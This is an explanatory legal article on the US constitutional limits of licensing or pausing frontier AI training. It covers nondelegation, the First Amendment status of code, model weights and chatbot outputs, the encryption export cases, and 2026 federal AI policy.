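# Constitutional limits on licensing or pausing frontier AI development in the United States

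## What a license or a pause would restrict, and which parts of the Constitution apply

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers produce these models in training runs, computations that can occupy tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. Engineers measure the size of a run by the number of arithmetic operations it performs. No general federal law in the United States requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. People who want to change that usually propose a license or a pause. A license is government permission that a developer must obtain before it trains a model, releases it or gives customers access to it. A pause is a law or government order that stops otherwise permitted training or release for a set time or until a condition is met.

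No court has ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to license or pause AI training. Lawyers therefore argue from decisions on other subjects, including encryption software, gold mines, steel mills and an article on the hydrogen bomb.

The debate over pausing AI began with little legal analysis. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Rinehart (2024), in *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?*, complained that the sentence about a moratorium was the letter's only legal content, and that the discussion that followed had barely considered what power a government would use. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have since examined the possible legal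 challenges at length. They favor restricting dangerous models, and their conclusions need some care because the abstract of the work, published as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark 2025), includes a warning from its publisher that the subject is outside the publisher's expertise and that the analysis is a starting point.

### The parts of a model

Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write. For an AI model, this is mainly the algorithms that train and run it. Other software translates source code into object code, the form that a computer executes. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, rather than in either kind of code. The weights and the model's architecture together make up the working model. The largest models have trillions of weights, and engineers cannot read them the way they read a program. Outputs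 are the text, images, computer code, or actions through other software that the finished model produces when someone uses it.

The distinction between hardware and software matters because the First Amendment protects speech, and software is more likely than hardware to count as speech. Mark and Scher put hardware outside the amendment altogether and software in a gray area.

### Where the government could step in

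Chips are the earliest point of control. A rule can restrict who may buy them, where they may go, or who may rent time on them. The federal government already licenses chips, but only for export. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, and that none had shipped by then. On November 16 the department issued an interim rule addressing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips through data centers in other countries. Chip controls are blunt because the same chips run weather forecasts and small models as well as large training runs.

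A rule on training restricts the computation itself, before there is a model to examine, so an official has to judge the danger from the size of the run, the developer's plans and the behavior of earlier models. Mark and Scher draw on older licensing regimes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a license to operate it, which would correspond to separate approvals for training and deploying a model. Mark and Scher would also have developers present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, before development begins.

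After training a model, a company can use it internally to write software or do research before releasing it. Mark and Scher's scheme has gates at training, the release of weights and customer access, but none for internal use, so a model that passed the first gate could be used inside the company indefinitely without a second review. A restriction on internal use would govern what a company does with its own property on its own premises, with no sale or publication involved.

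Releasing a model's weights means publishing its numerical parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Nobody can recall the copies once they spread, so a rule has to apply before release, and a rule at this stage looks more like a ban on publishing than a rule at any other stage. When a developer instead offers access through a service, it keeps the weights on its own machines and customers send requests to it. The developer can cut off access within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after an export order that took two of its models offline. A rule on access also affects customers, who lose the use of the model's outputs.

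### The example statute

The later sections apply each doctrine to one hypothetical law, which is neither enacted nor pending in Congress. Its terms are as follows.

- Nobody may begin a training run above 10^27 operations (a one followed by 27 zeros) without a license from the Commerce Department.
- The department must decide each application within 90 days. It refuses the license if it finds that the run, or the model that would come out of it, poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.
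- The department may halt a run for 180 days on the same ground.

A hundred thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about nine and a half months to reach the threshold of 10^27 operations. That is a fair rate for the standard training chip of 2023. The threshold is ten times the 10^26 operations at which President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, required developers to report to the government. The order did not require them to wait for approval before training.

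If the threshold is a number of computing operations, a developer can work out before a training run whether the law applies. But that number doesn't measure what the model can do, so the law would require a license for a harmless model trained above the threshold and not for a dangerous one trained below it.

The example statute regulates only training. It does not cover research papers, the release of weights, or what a model may say to a user, and these omissions will help defend it against a free speech challenge. The 180-day halt raises a different problem because it would leave very expensive equipment idle in the middle of a training run.

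### The constitutional provisions

A licensing or pause law would rest on Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce, one of the legislative powers Article I gives it. Because Article I gives those powers to Congress, it cannot simply hand them to an agency. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's decisions, and in the example statute that principle would have to come from the words "unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm". Article I also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or group without a trial. Article II gives the president the executive power and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

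The First Amendment bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The government can owe compensation even when the owner keeps the property, if a restriction on its use is severe enough; lawyers call this a regulatory taking. Mark and Scher discuss due process under the Fourteenth Amendment, but that amendment binds the states. A developer challenging a federal licensing requirement would invoke the Fifth, which courts read as imposing much the same requirements, including equal protection.

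In a speech case, judges choose among several standards for how closely to examine the law, and that choice often decides the outcome.

| Standard | When a court applies it | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law regulates conduct or commerce and does not burden protected speech | A rational link to a legitimate interest; the challenger has to disprove it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech incidentally, for reasons unrelated to its content | The government must show an important interest and a burden on speech not substantially greater than that interest needs |
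| Strict scrutiny | The law takes aim at the content of speech | The government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means |
| Presumption against prior restraint | A rule or order forbids speech before it occurs | The government must overcome a presumption that the restraint is unconstitutional |

Laws nearly always survive the first of these standards and seldom survive strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny can go either way.

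Mark and Scher distinguish the classic kind of prior restraint, an outright ban on publishing something, from the administrative kind, in which a speaker must get a permit. They say that to justify a classic restraint, the government must prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Courts have been more willing to accept permit systems with safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide within a short fixed period and bear the burden of proof, and that a judge rule promptly. The example statute sets a 90-day deadline but, as written, does not provide for a ruling by a judge.

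### An act of Congress and an order from the president

The same licensing requirement could be valid if Congress enacted it but void if a president ordered it. A statute binds private companies directly, as long as it is constitutional. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind a company only if a statute or the president's own constitutional powers authorize it.

Three existing statutes are most often cited as possible support for a license or pause. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president prioritize contracts, allocate materials and gather industrial information for national defense. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology with military uses. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president regulate foreign transactions after declaring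 an emergency over a foreign threat. None of them mentions a license for training AI models in the United States. Rinehart found no clear provision in the DPA or in the president's emergency powers for stopping domestic AI development, and thought Congress would probably have to write one. Mark and Scher say briefly that emergency law might apply to dangerous AI in a true emergency, but they too expect that a standing license would require Congress to act.

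Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. An agency that stretches an old statute to make such a decision is vulnerable to challenge. The doctrine would be a weak basis for challenging licensing under the example statute, which expressly grants the power to license training. The nondelegation doctrine instead limits the power that Congress itself may give an agency.

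Executive orders are also easier to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty.

### Federal law in December 2026

The United States still has no general federal license for training, releasing or offering a frontier model. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026) describes the federal measures in place this autumn as largely voluntary and industry-led, and the mandatory ones, such as the FRONTIER Act and competing proposals, as not yet law. Some states go further, but without requiring a license or otherwise making training depend on the state's consent. New York, for instance, requires large developers to register by January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), and will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

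The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It tells several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The example statute instead sets its threshold by a count of operations. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*; the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness.

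Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This only denies that the section itself creates such a power. Another clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, including export control. A third says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to enforce section 3(c). The disclaimer also gave up little power. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have set up mandatory licensing without invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one.

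Critics dispute that the review is voluntary in practice. On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had produced an involuntary preapproval regime, citing the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model and the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, apparently to only a small set of US companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. The detailed framework would help settle the dispute, but the administration finalized it in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) still could not establish which models it covers.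 The critics have good evidence that particular companies were pressured, but they have not shown that developers have a legal duty to submit models for review. A developer that gives in to an informal request also has no written order to challenge.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new official term for AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promises internal controls on its models during training and deployment, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The accord also says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

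Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, and have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The published terms have the companies check themselves and give the federal government no power to refuse or halt a training run.

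The Trump administration has not said whether it wants the power to license or pause frontier AI development. In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes it as a coordinating body rather than a regulator. According to the article, a report is due within 120 days on topics including what role the government should play in managing the technology.

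## The encryption export cases: are code and model weights speech?

In the 1990s the federal government required a license to export encryption software. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it, and intelligence agencies feared that strong encryption abroad would prevent them from monitoring foreign communications. Daniel Bernstein, Philip Karn and Peter Junger each wanted to share encryption programs, and each sued, arguing that the rules made him ask permission to speak. Judges had to decide whether text that also operates a machine counts as speech.

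### Three challenges to the encryption rules

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method he named Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and in source code that ran to fewer than four printed pages, and he later wrote the code out as instructions in English. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish, officials classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed a license for the paper, the code and the instructions. They dropped the requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

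Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a protest. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which convert data into a short code that nobody can turn back into the original. He thought this distinction absurd and wanted to show how easily a programmer could build encryption around a public hash function. His code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

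In December 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Under the department's rules, posting encryption source code on a website that people abroad could open counted as an export, unless the person posting it took precautions to keep them out. Officials judged each application by whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the department but not to a court.

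A trial judge ruled for Bernstein, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed 2–1. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) relied on unrebutted statements from cryptographers and programmers, who said that people in their field express ideas in source code because plain English leaves out the details on which security depends. She compared this to economists' use of graphs.

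The government replied that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can run a computer without telling its user anything. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot use source code until another program has translated it, and that a text keeps its protection even if it also has a function. Otherwise, she reasoned, the government could restrain speech once computers could respond to spoken commands. The rules covered only exports, but this did not help the government because the case concerned Bernstein's right to speak, not the right of foreigners to hear him.

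Fletcher then found that officials' discretion over licenses had no real limit and that the procedure lacked the safeguards of *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case. Officials could avoid the 90-day limit by referring an application to the president, and the rules allowed no judicial review. *Freedman* also requires the censor to start the court case, but Fletcher left open whether that requirement applied here because Supreme Court justices had disagreed over whether every licensing scheme must meet it.

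Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow and that much software "surely is not" expressive. Judge Nelson, in dissent, regarded source code as a building tool. He argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to keep their messages secret and have no interest in reading the code, and that the rules covered encryption hardware as well as software. He would not have let Bernstein challenge the rules as a whole, but thought Bernstein might still show that they were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work.

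The victory lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) announced in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* that the court's judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and he withdrew the opinion. The government loosened its encryption rules in January 2000. The rehearing became moot and never took place, as Judge Krause (2026) noted in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later case about code.

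Karn, an engineer, had already lost a similar case in 1996. He asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several encryption methods, and about a diskette that held essentially the same code. The department allowed the book to be exported without a license but required one for the diskette. Someone with the book had to type or scan the code before running it.

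A federal trial judge in Washington, D.C., assumed that the code on the diskette was speech and still ruled for the government. He reasoned that the department restricted the diskette because of what the code could do on a computer, not because of the ideas it conveyed, so he applied intermediate scrutiny and found the burden on speech acceptable. In 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing, the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the free speech question.

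The Commerce Department kept the distinction between print and disk, although it reserved the right to restrict printed code that a machine could easily scan. The exemption for print supports the government's claim that it was concerned only with function, as Nelson argued in his *Bernstein* dissent. But it also weakens the security argument for the license, because a foreign programmer could buy the book and type the code in.

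Junger was a law professor who wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The government let him export his textbook without a license but required one for his programs. A trial judge in Ohio ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that people usually export encryption code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas". The Sixth Circuit disagreed in 2000 and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Unlike Fletcher, the Sixth Circuit judges did not require evidence that people in Junger's field used code expressively. They held that the code's function mattered only at the next step, when a court weighs the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back for that weighing and never decided whether the encryption rules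 were valid.

No appeals court decision against the encryption license therefore remains in force. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption rules in the 1990s, still cites those cases for the principle that "code is speech", although none of the three plaintiffs won a ruling that broad. It did so most recently against the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models.

### Regulating what code does

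The next major case concerned a program that unlocked DVDs. Eric Corley had posted its source and object code online, and film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools that break copy protection. Krause recounts that in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated code differently depending on who or what receives it. A programmer who sends commands to a computer is not speaking in the constitutional sense. Communication with a program's user may be speech, depending on whether it engages the user's mind or merely makes something happen. The court presumed that code one programmer shares with another is speech, whether source or object code, because the other programmer can learn from it.

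Corley still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban because it targeted only the code's capacity to unlock discs. A developer who proves that its code is speech therefore gets closer review of the law but may still lose the case. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) draw on this reasoning in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* to defend SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers. They argue that such duties would survive intermediate scrutiny even if a court found model weights partly expressive.

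The State Department, meanwhile, continued to license exports of technical data about weapons, and could refuse a license whenever it thought refusal "otherwise advisable". Stagg, an export-controls law firm, wanted to use published technical data as examples in its talks and on its website. Two notices from the department suggested that the firm might need permission, either because nobody had authorized the original publication or because combining published data could create something new. Under the rules, sharing controlled data with a foreigner in the audience counted as an export, and a willful violation could bring 20 years in prison. The firm argued that the scheme gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked the *Freedman* safeguards.

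The Second Circuit never reached that argument. Leval (2020), in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State*, read the rules as exempting whatever the public can find in bookstores and libraries, with or without government approval. Compiling such material does not end the exemption. The firm had therefore never needed a license for its plans, and the court dismissed the case as moot. More than two decades after Bernstein sued, a licensing scheme with many of the same faults still applied to technical speech, without a ruling on its safeguards. A developer that wants to challenge an AI licensing requirement should therefore describe plans that the requirement clearly covers.

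Leval also left open whether the exemption covers material from the internet, because the firm's complaint had not raised the question. He wrote that changing the technical content of public data would bring back the license requirement. If the government licensed model weights under similar rules, a developer might need a license to release a retrained version of a published model but not to copy the original.

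### A test that depends on how people use the code

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including an untraceable single-shot plastic pistol. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun parts, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

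The Third Circuit ruled against them in February 2026. Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code, but held that it does not cover purely functional code and that the challenger must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. She rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison with musical scores, reasoning that composing and playing music are always expressive, whereas code can do a job without conveying anything. She also reasoned that code does not become speech just because someone could learn from it, any more than a bank robbery becomes speech because it would teach an onlooker how to rob a bank. She thought code was closer to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical products even though they convey information.

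Under Krause's test, a court must consider the technical form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what purpose the code serves, and what it communicates, if anything. The company failed because it listed file types in its complaint and asserted in general terms that every file had scientific, artistic or political value, without explaining what the files did or expressed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add those facts, but it declined, so the Third Circuit never decided whether files for printing guns are speech.

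Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) read the decision as improving technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code. That reading is fair for companies in the Third Circuit, which had not ruled on the question before, but the court's test requires a challenger to prove much more than the Sixth Circuit's approach does. In April the court refused to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", contending that the appeals courts now disagree. Unless the Supreme Court takes up that question, the law that applies will depend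 on where a developer sues.

| Decision | Federal courts that must follow it | What it settles there |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (Ninth Circuit, 1999) | None, because the court withdrew the opinion | Nothing, though judges may find the reasoning persuasive |
| *Karn* (trial court, 1996) | None, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind another | Nothing |
| *Junger* (Sixth Circuit, 2000) | Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio, Tennessee | Source code is speech, and rules aimed at its function face intermediate scrutiny |
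| *Corley* (Second Circuit, 2001) | Connecticut, New York, Vermont | Code shared between programmers can be speech, but the government may regulate its function |
| *Stagg* (Second Circuit, 2020) | Connecticut, New York, Vermont | The arms export rules, as they then stood, require no license to republish what bookstores and libraries offer |
| *Defense Distributed* (Third Circuit, 2026) | Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, U.S. Virgin Islands | A challenger must show that the restricted use of code is expressive |

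Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all headquartered in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion was the only one in this group that would have bound federal courts in the state.

### Are model weights speech?

Weights are neither source code nor object code, so they fit these categories badly. Other software reads them and does arithmetic with them.

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that train and run a model, but not the weights. Engineers write these algorithms in languages such as Python, discuss them and learn many of them in graduate courses, so a developer could offer the kind of evidence that the cryptographers gave in *Bernstein*. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and Mark and Scher regard them as instructions to a machine. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive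 even though its elevator shafts and foundations are not. They also caution that a company's proprietary algorithms raise different concerns from an academic's published ones.

Mark and Scher rely heavily on a comparison between weights and object code, and they wrongly report that the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that object code is speech. Judge Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle involved none, and the judges in *Corley* presumed that object code is speech when programmers exchange it. Mark and Scher's argument gained better support five months after they published, when Judge Krause held that purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment.

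Salib and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by applying the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone intend to convey a particular message and that an audience be likely to understand it. They think the weights of a general-purpose model almost never meet either condition, because a machine process produces them and nobody can read a message in them. A court could protect the outputs that people read and still allow limits on distributing the weights.

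The opposing case starts from what researchers do with published weights. They can test what the internal parts of a model respond to, change some of the numbers and observe the effect, and check the developer's claims about how the model works. As proof that people cannot read weights, Salib and colleagues mention that leading experts spent months and large amounts of computing power to begin to understand one medium-sized model, but this also shows that scientists study weights and learn from them. A university laboratory that releases weights alongside a paper, so that others can examine the model, is closer to Bernstein than to a software vendor. It could also rely on *Corley*, where the judges protected code that passes from one programmer to another even in a form meant for machines.

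Krause's short answer to this argument would be that the capacity to teach is not enough. But her test also considers a release's purpose and intended recipients, and the laboratory has a good case on both. A company that releases a flagship model so that businesses can build products on it has a weaker case. Under her test, the same kind of file could be speech in one release and a product in another, so a developer would find it easier to challenge a rule as applied to its own release than to get the whole rule struck down.

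A second argument for protection rests on how developers make the weights. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, nearly reverses Mark and Scher's ranking. He regards algorithms as instructions, which courts usually let the government regulate under intermediate scrutiny, but he regards a language model's weights as data representing a body of human speech. People decide what goes into that body and how much each part counts. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce very different results from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated presenting a curated collection of other people's speech as expressive, even when an algorithm does the curating. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the curation of a model differently.

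He also argues that the First Amendment can protect weights even though nobody can read them. Nobody can read the etchings on a CD or the pulses in a fiber-optic cable either, and the First Amendment still protects the music and text they carry. Paradis concedes that a model does not reproduce its sources as a disc does, and that it generally does not convey a discrete idea as a sentence does, but he points out that the Supreme Court protects music without asking what it means.

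Paradis's comparison of weights with a disc is weaker than his argument from curation. A disc holds a work that somebody made and a listener will recognize, while a model can produce an unlimited variety of text that nobody composed. The curation argument is stronger because developers do make choices about training data that reflect a point of view. But the platforms in *NetChoice* presented a selection of posts for people to read, and weights do not present the training text to anyone. Paradis also draws on copyright law, which protects a compilation for the choices of its compiler. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that copyright covers weights, since a court could regard them as purely functional. Their doubt weakens the analogy somewhat but does not settle the constitutional question, because the First Amendment protects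 much material that nobody can own, such as facts.

No court has decided how the First Amendment applies to model weights. A rule that weights are never speech would be hard to reconcile with *Corley* or with Krause's attention to context. Applying strict scrutiny to every rule about weights would protect them far more than any of these judges protected code, even source code that people write and read. The most likely result is some protection for releases that serve research or discussion, with intermediate scrutiny for rules that target what a model can do.

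The distinction in *Karn* between a book and a diskette also has no real equivalent for model weights. At a thousand numbers to a page, a model with a trillion weights would fill a billion pages, and nobody would learn anything by reading them. If the government required a license to release weights, it could still leave papers about the model unrestricted, but it could not claim, as it did with encryption, that the restricted material was available in print.

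### The example statute

The encryption rules restricted sharing encryption programs but left people in the United States free to run them on their own computers. The example statute restricts only the computation, not publication.

None of the plaintiffs in these cases won a right to run a program. Starting a training run means sending commands to machines, and the Second Circuit held that such commands are not speech. Under Krause's test, the developer would have to show that the computation itself communicates ideas, and it is unclear who would receive them while the chips are running.

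A developer's better argument is that training creates something the developer intends to publish. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of doctors' prescribing records, the Supreme Court wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". Paradis would apply strict scrutiny to any law that targets the size or development of language models, and a threshold set in computing operations is close to a limit on size. Krause, however, treated the *Sorrell* sentence as a remark that did not decide the case, which turned on the state's attempt to suppress marketing messages it disliked. The example statute counts operations regardless of what the training data contain, and it applies equally to protein models and chatbots. Any burden it places on speech is therefore incidental at most, so strict scrutiny is unlikely.

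The licensing officials' discretion is a more serious weakness. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a newspaper challenged an ordinance that let a mayor decide who could place news racks on city property. The Supreme Court held that a publisher can challenge such a scheme without first applying for a permit if officials have wide discretion and the activity is closely tied to expression. The Court distinguished building permits because, although a city could use one to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, it would rarely have the chance, so the permit would not be a useful tool of censorship. Fletcher thought the encryption license was different because it applied directly and regularly to scientific writing. She cited evidence that software vendors avoided criticizing the licensing process because they feared the officials who ran it.

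A training license resembles a building permit because it governs the construction of something that may or may not be used for speech. But as with the encryption license, a small number of companies would have to apply repeatedly, since they would need the Commerce Department's approval for each new large model. The department would judge them by a standard as open-ended as "unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm", so they would have the same reason as the encryption vendors to withhold criticism. The department could also misuse the standard to refuse a model because of the opinions it might express. Even Salib and colleagues, who defend safety rules, agree that courts should strike down a law that forbids AI systems to criticize the government. Congress could reduce the danger by defining catastrophic harm in terms of physical capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon,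 and by barring the department from considering political viewpoint.

If a court did treat the training license as a license for speech, the statute's deadline would be stricter than the one in the encryption rules, because the 90-day limit has no exception for referral to the president. Its provision for judicial review, however, would fall short of what *Freedman* requires. A developer denied a license could ordinarily sue under general administrative law, but the developer would have to start the case, and the judge would have no deadline for deciding it. In response, the government could cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), decided after the encryption cases, in which the Supreme Court held that a permit system for speech in a public park did not need the *Freedman* procedures because it was content-neutral. The Court still required adequate standards for officials' decisions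 and effective judicial review.

The statute would be more vulnerable if Congress extended it to the release of weights, because officials would be reviewing something a developer wants to publish. A university laboratory could also supply the evidence of expressive use that Defense Distributed left out. An exemption for research releases would defeat the purpose, since anyone could download dangerous weights from a university as easily as from a company. Congress would do better to build the *Freedman* safeguards into the release rule, which would require the department to go to court within a fixed time and prove the danger.

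## Garcia v. Character Technologies: are a model's outputs protected speech?

Unlike a model's weights, many of its outputs are ordinary sentences that people can read. The First Amendment protects sentences that people write. If it also protects sentences that a model generates, a developer could challenge the refusal of a training license on the ground that officials objected to what the model would tell its users. A federal judge faced the question of whether a model's outputs are protected speech in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

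### The lawsuit and the ruling of May 2025

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI versions of fictional characters, celebrities and professionals. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with chatbots imitating characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after messaging it. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She claimed, among other things, that the app was a defective product and that the defendants had been negligent in releasing it. These details come from her complaint, which a judge must assume to be true when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

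The defendants asked the court to dismiss every claim, arguing that the chatbot's words were speech that users had a right to receive, so a court could not make the company pay damages for them. A damages award can violate the First Amendment just as a statute can. The free speech group FIRE, in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, traces this rule to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court treated a state's use of its libel law against a newspaper as an exercise of state power.

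In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights (*Order*, 2025). A party usually cannot assert someone else's rights, but the Supreme Court had once let a beer vendor challenge a law that kept her from selling to young men, and Conway thought a chatbot company stood in a similar position toward its customers. She noted that the chatbot itself is not a person and has no constitutional rights.

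However, Conway was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants compared it with characters in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and with conversations on social media, but she found that they had not explained why the resemblance mattered. The Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and the player's part in a virtual world. The defendants needed to show that words strung together by a language model are also expressive, and Conway found that they had only asserted it.

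Conway therefore left open, for a later stage, whether chatbot output is speech, and let most of Garcia's claims go forward. She also had to decide whether an app can be a defective product, since courts generally do not apply product liability to ideas or words. She allowed product liability claims over the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages and the human mannerisms programmed into its characters, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

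### Justice Barrett's question in *Moody v. NetChoice*

Conway took her main guidance from *Moody v. NetChoice*. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large social media platforms remove or rank users' posts. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered everything the laws might cover. But the majority endorsed the principle that curating other people's posts is expressive, which Paradis applies to weights.

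Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but in a separate opinion she asked how far that reasoning extends. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out a human choice. Barrett doubted that any human being chooses to exclude a message when the owners instead tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a language model decide which posts those are. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this second situation.

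*Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that Barrett had been discussing how platforms handle content from third parties. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) also disputed Conway's reliance on Barrett. The criticism has force because Barrett raised a question without answering it, and no other justice joined her opinion. Her question was also about whether a platform speaks, whereas the defendants in *Garcia* relied on users' right to receive speech. Conway accepted that users have this right, then tested it by asking whether the company had made an expressive choice. In Conway's defense, a right to receive speech presupposes that there is speech to receive.

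### The settlement and the cases that followed

The parties told the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida on January 7, 2026, that they had settled, and the court dismissed and closed the case, according to its June 2026 *Order* in a dispute over lawyers' fees. Nolan (2026) reported an agreement in principle covering several suits in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's provisional view and binds no other court.

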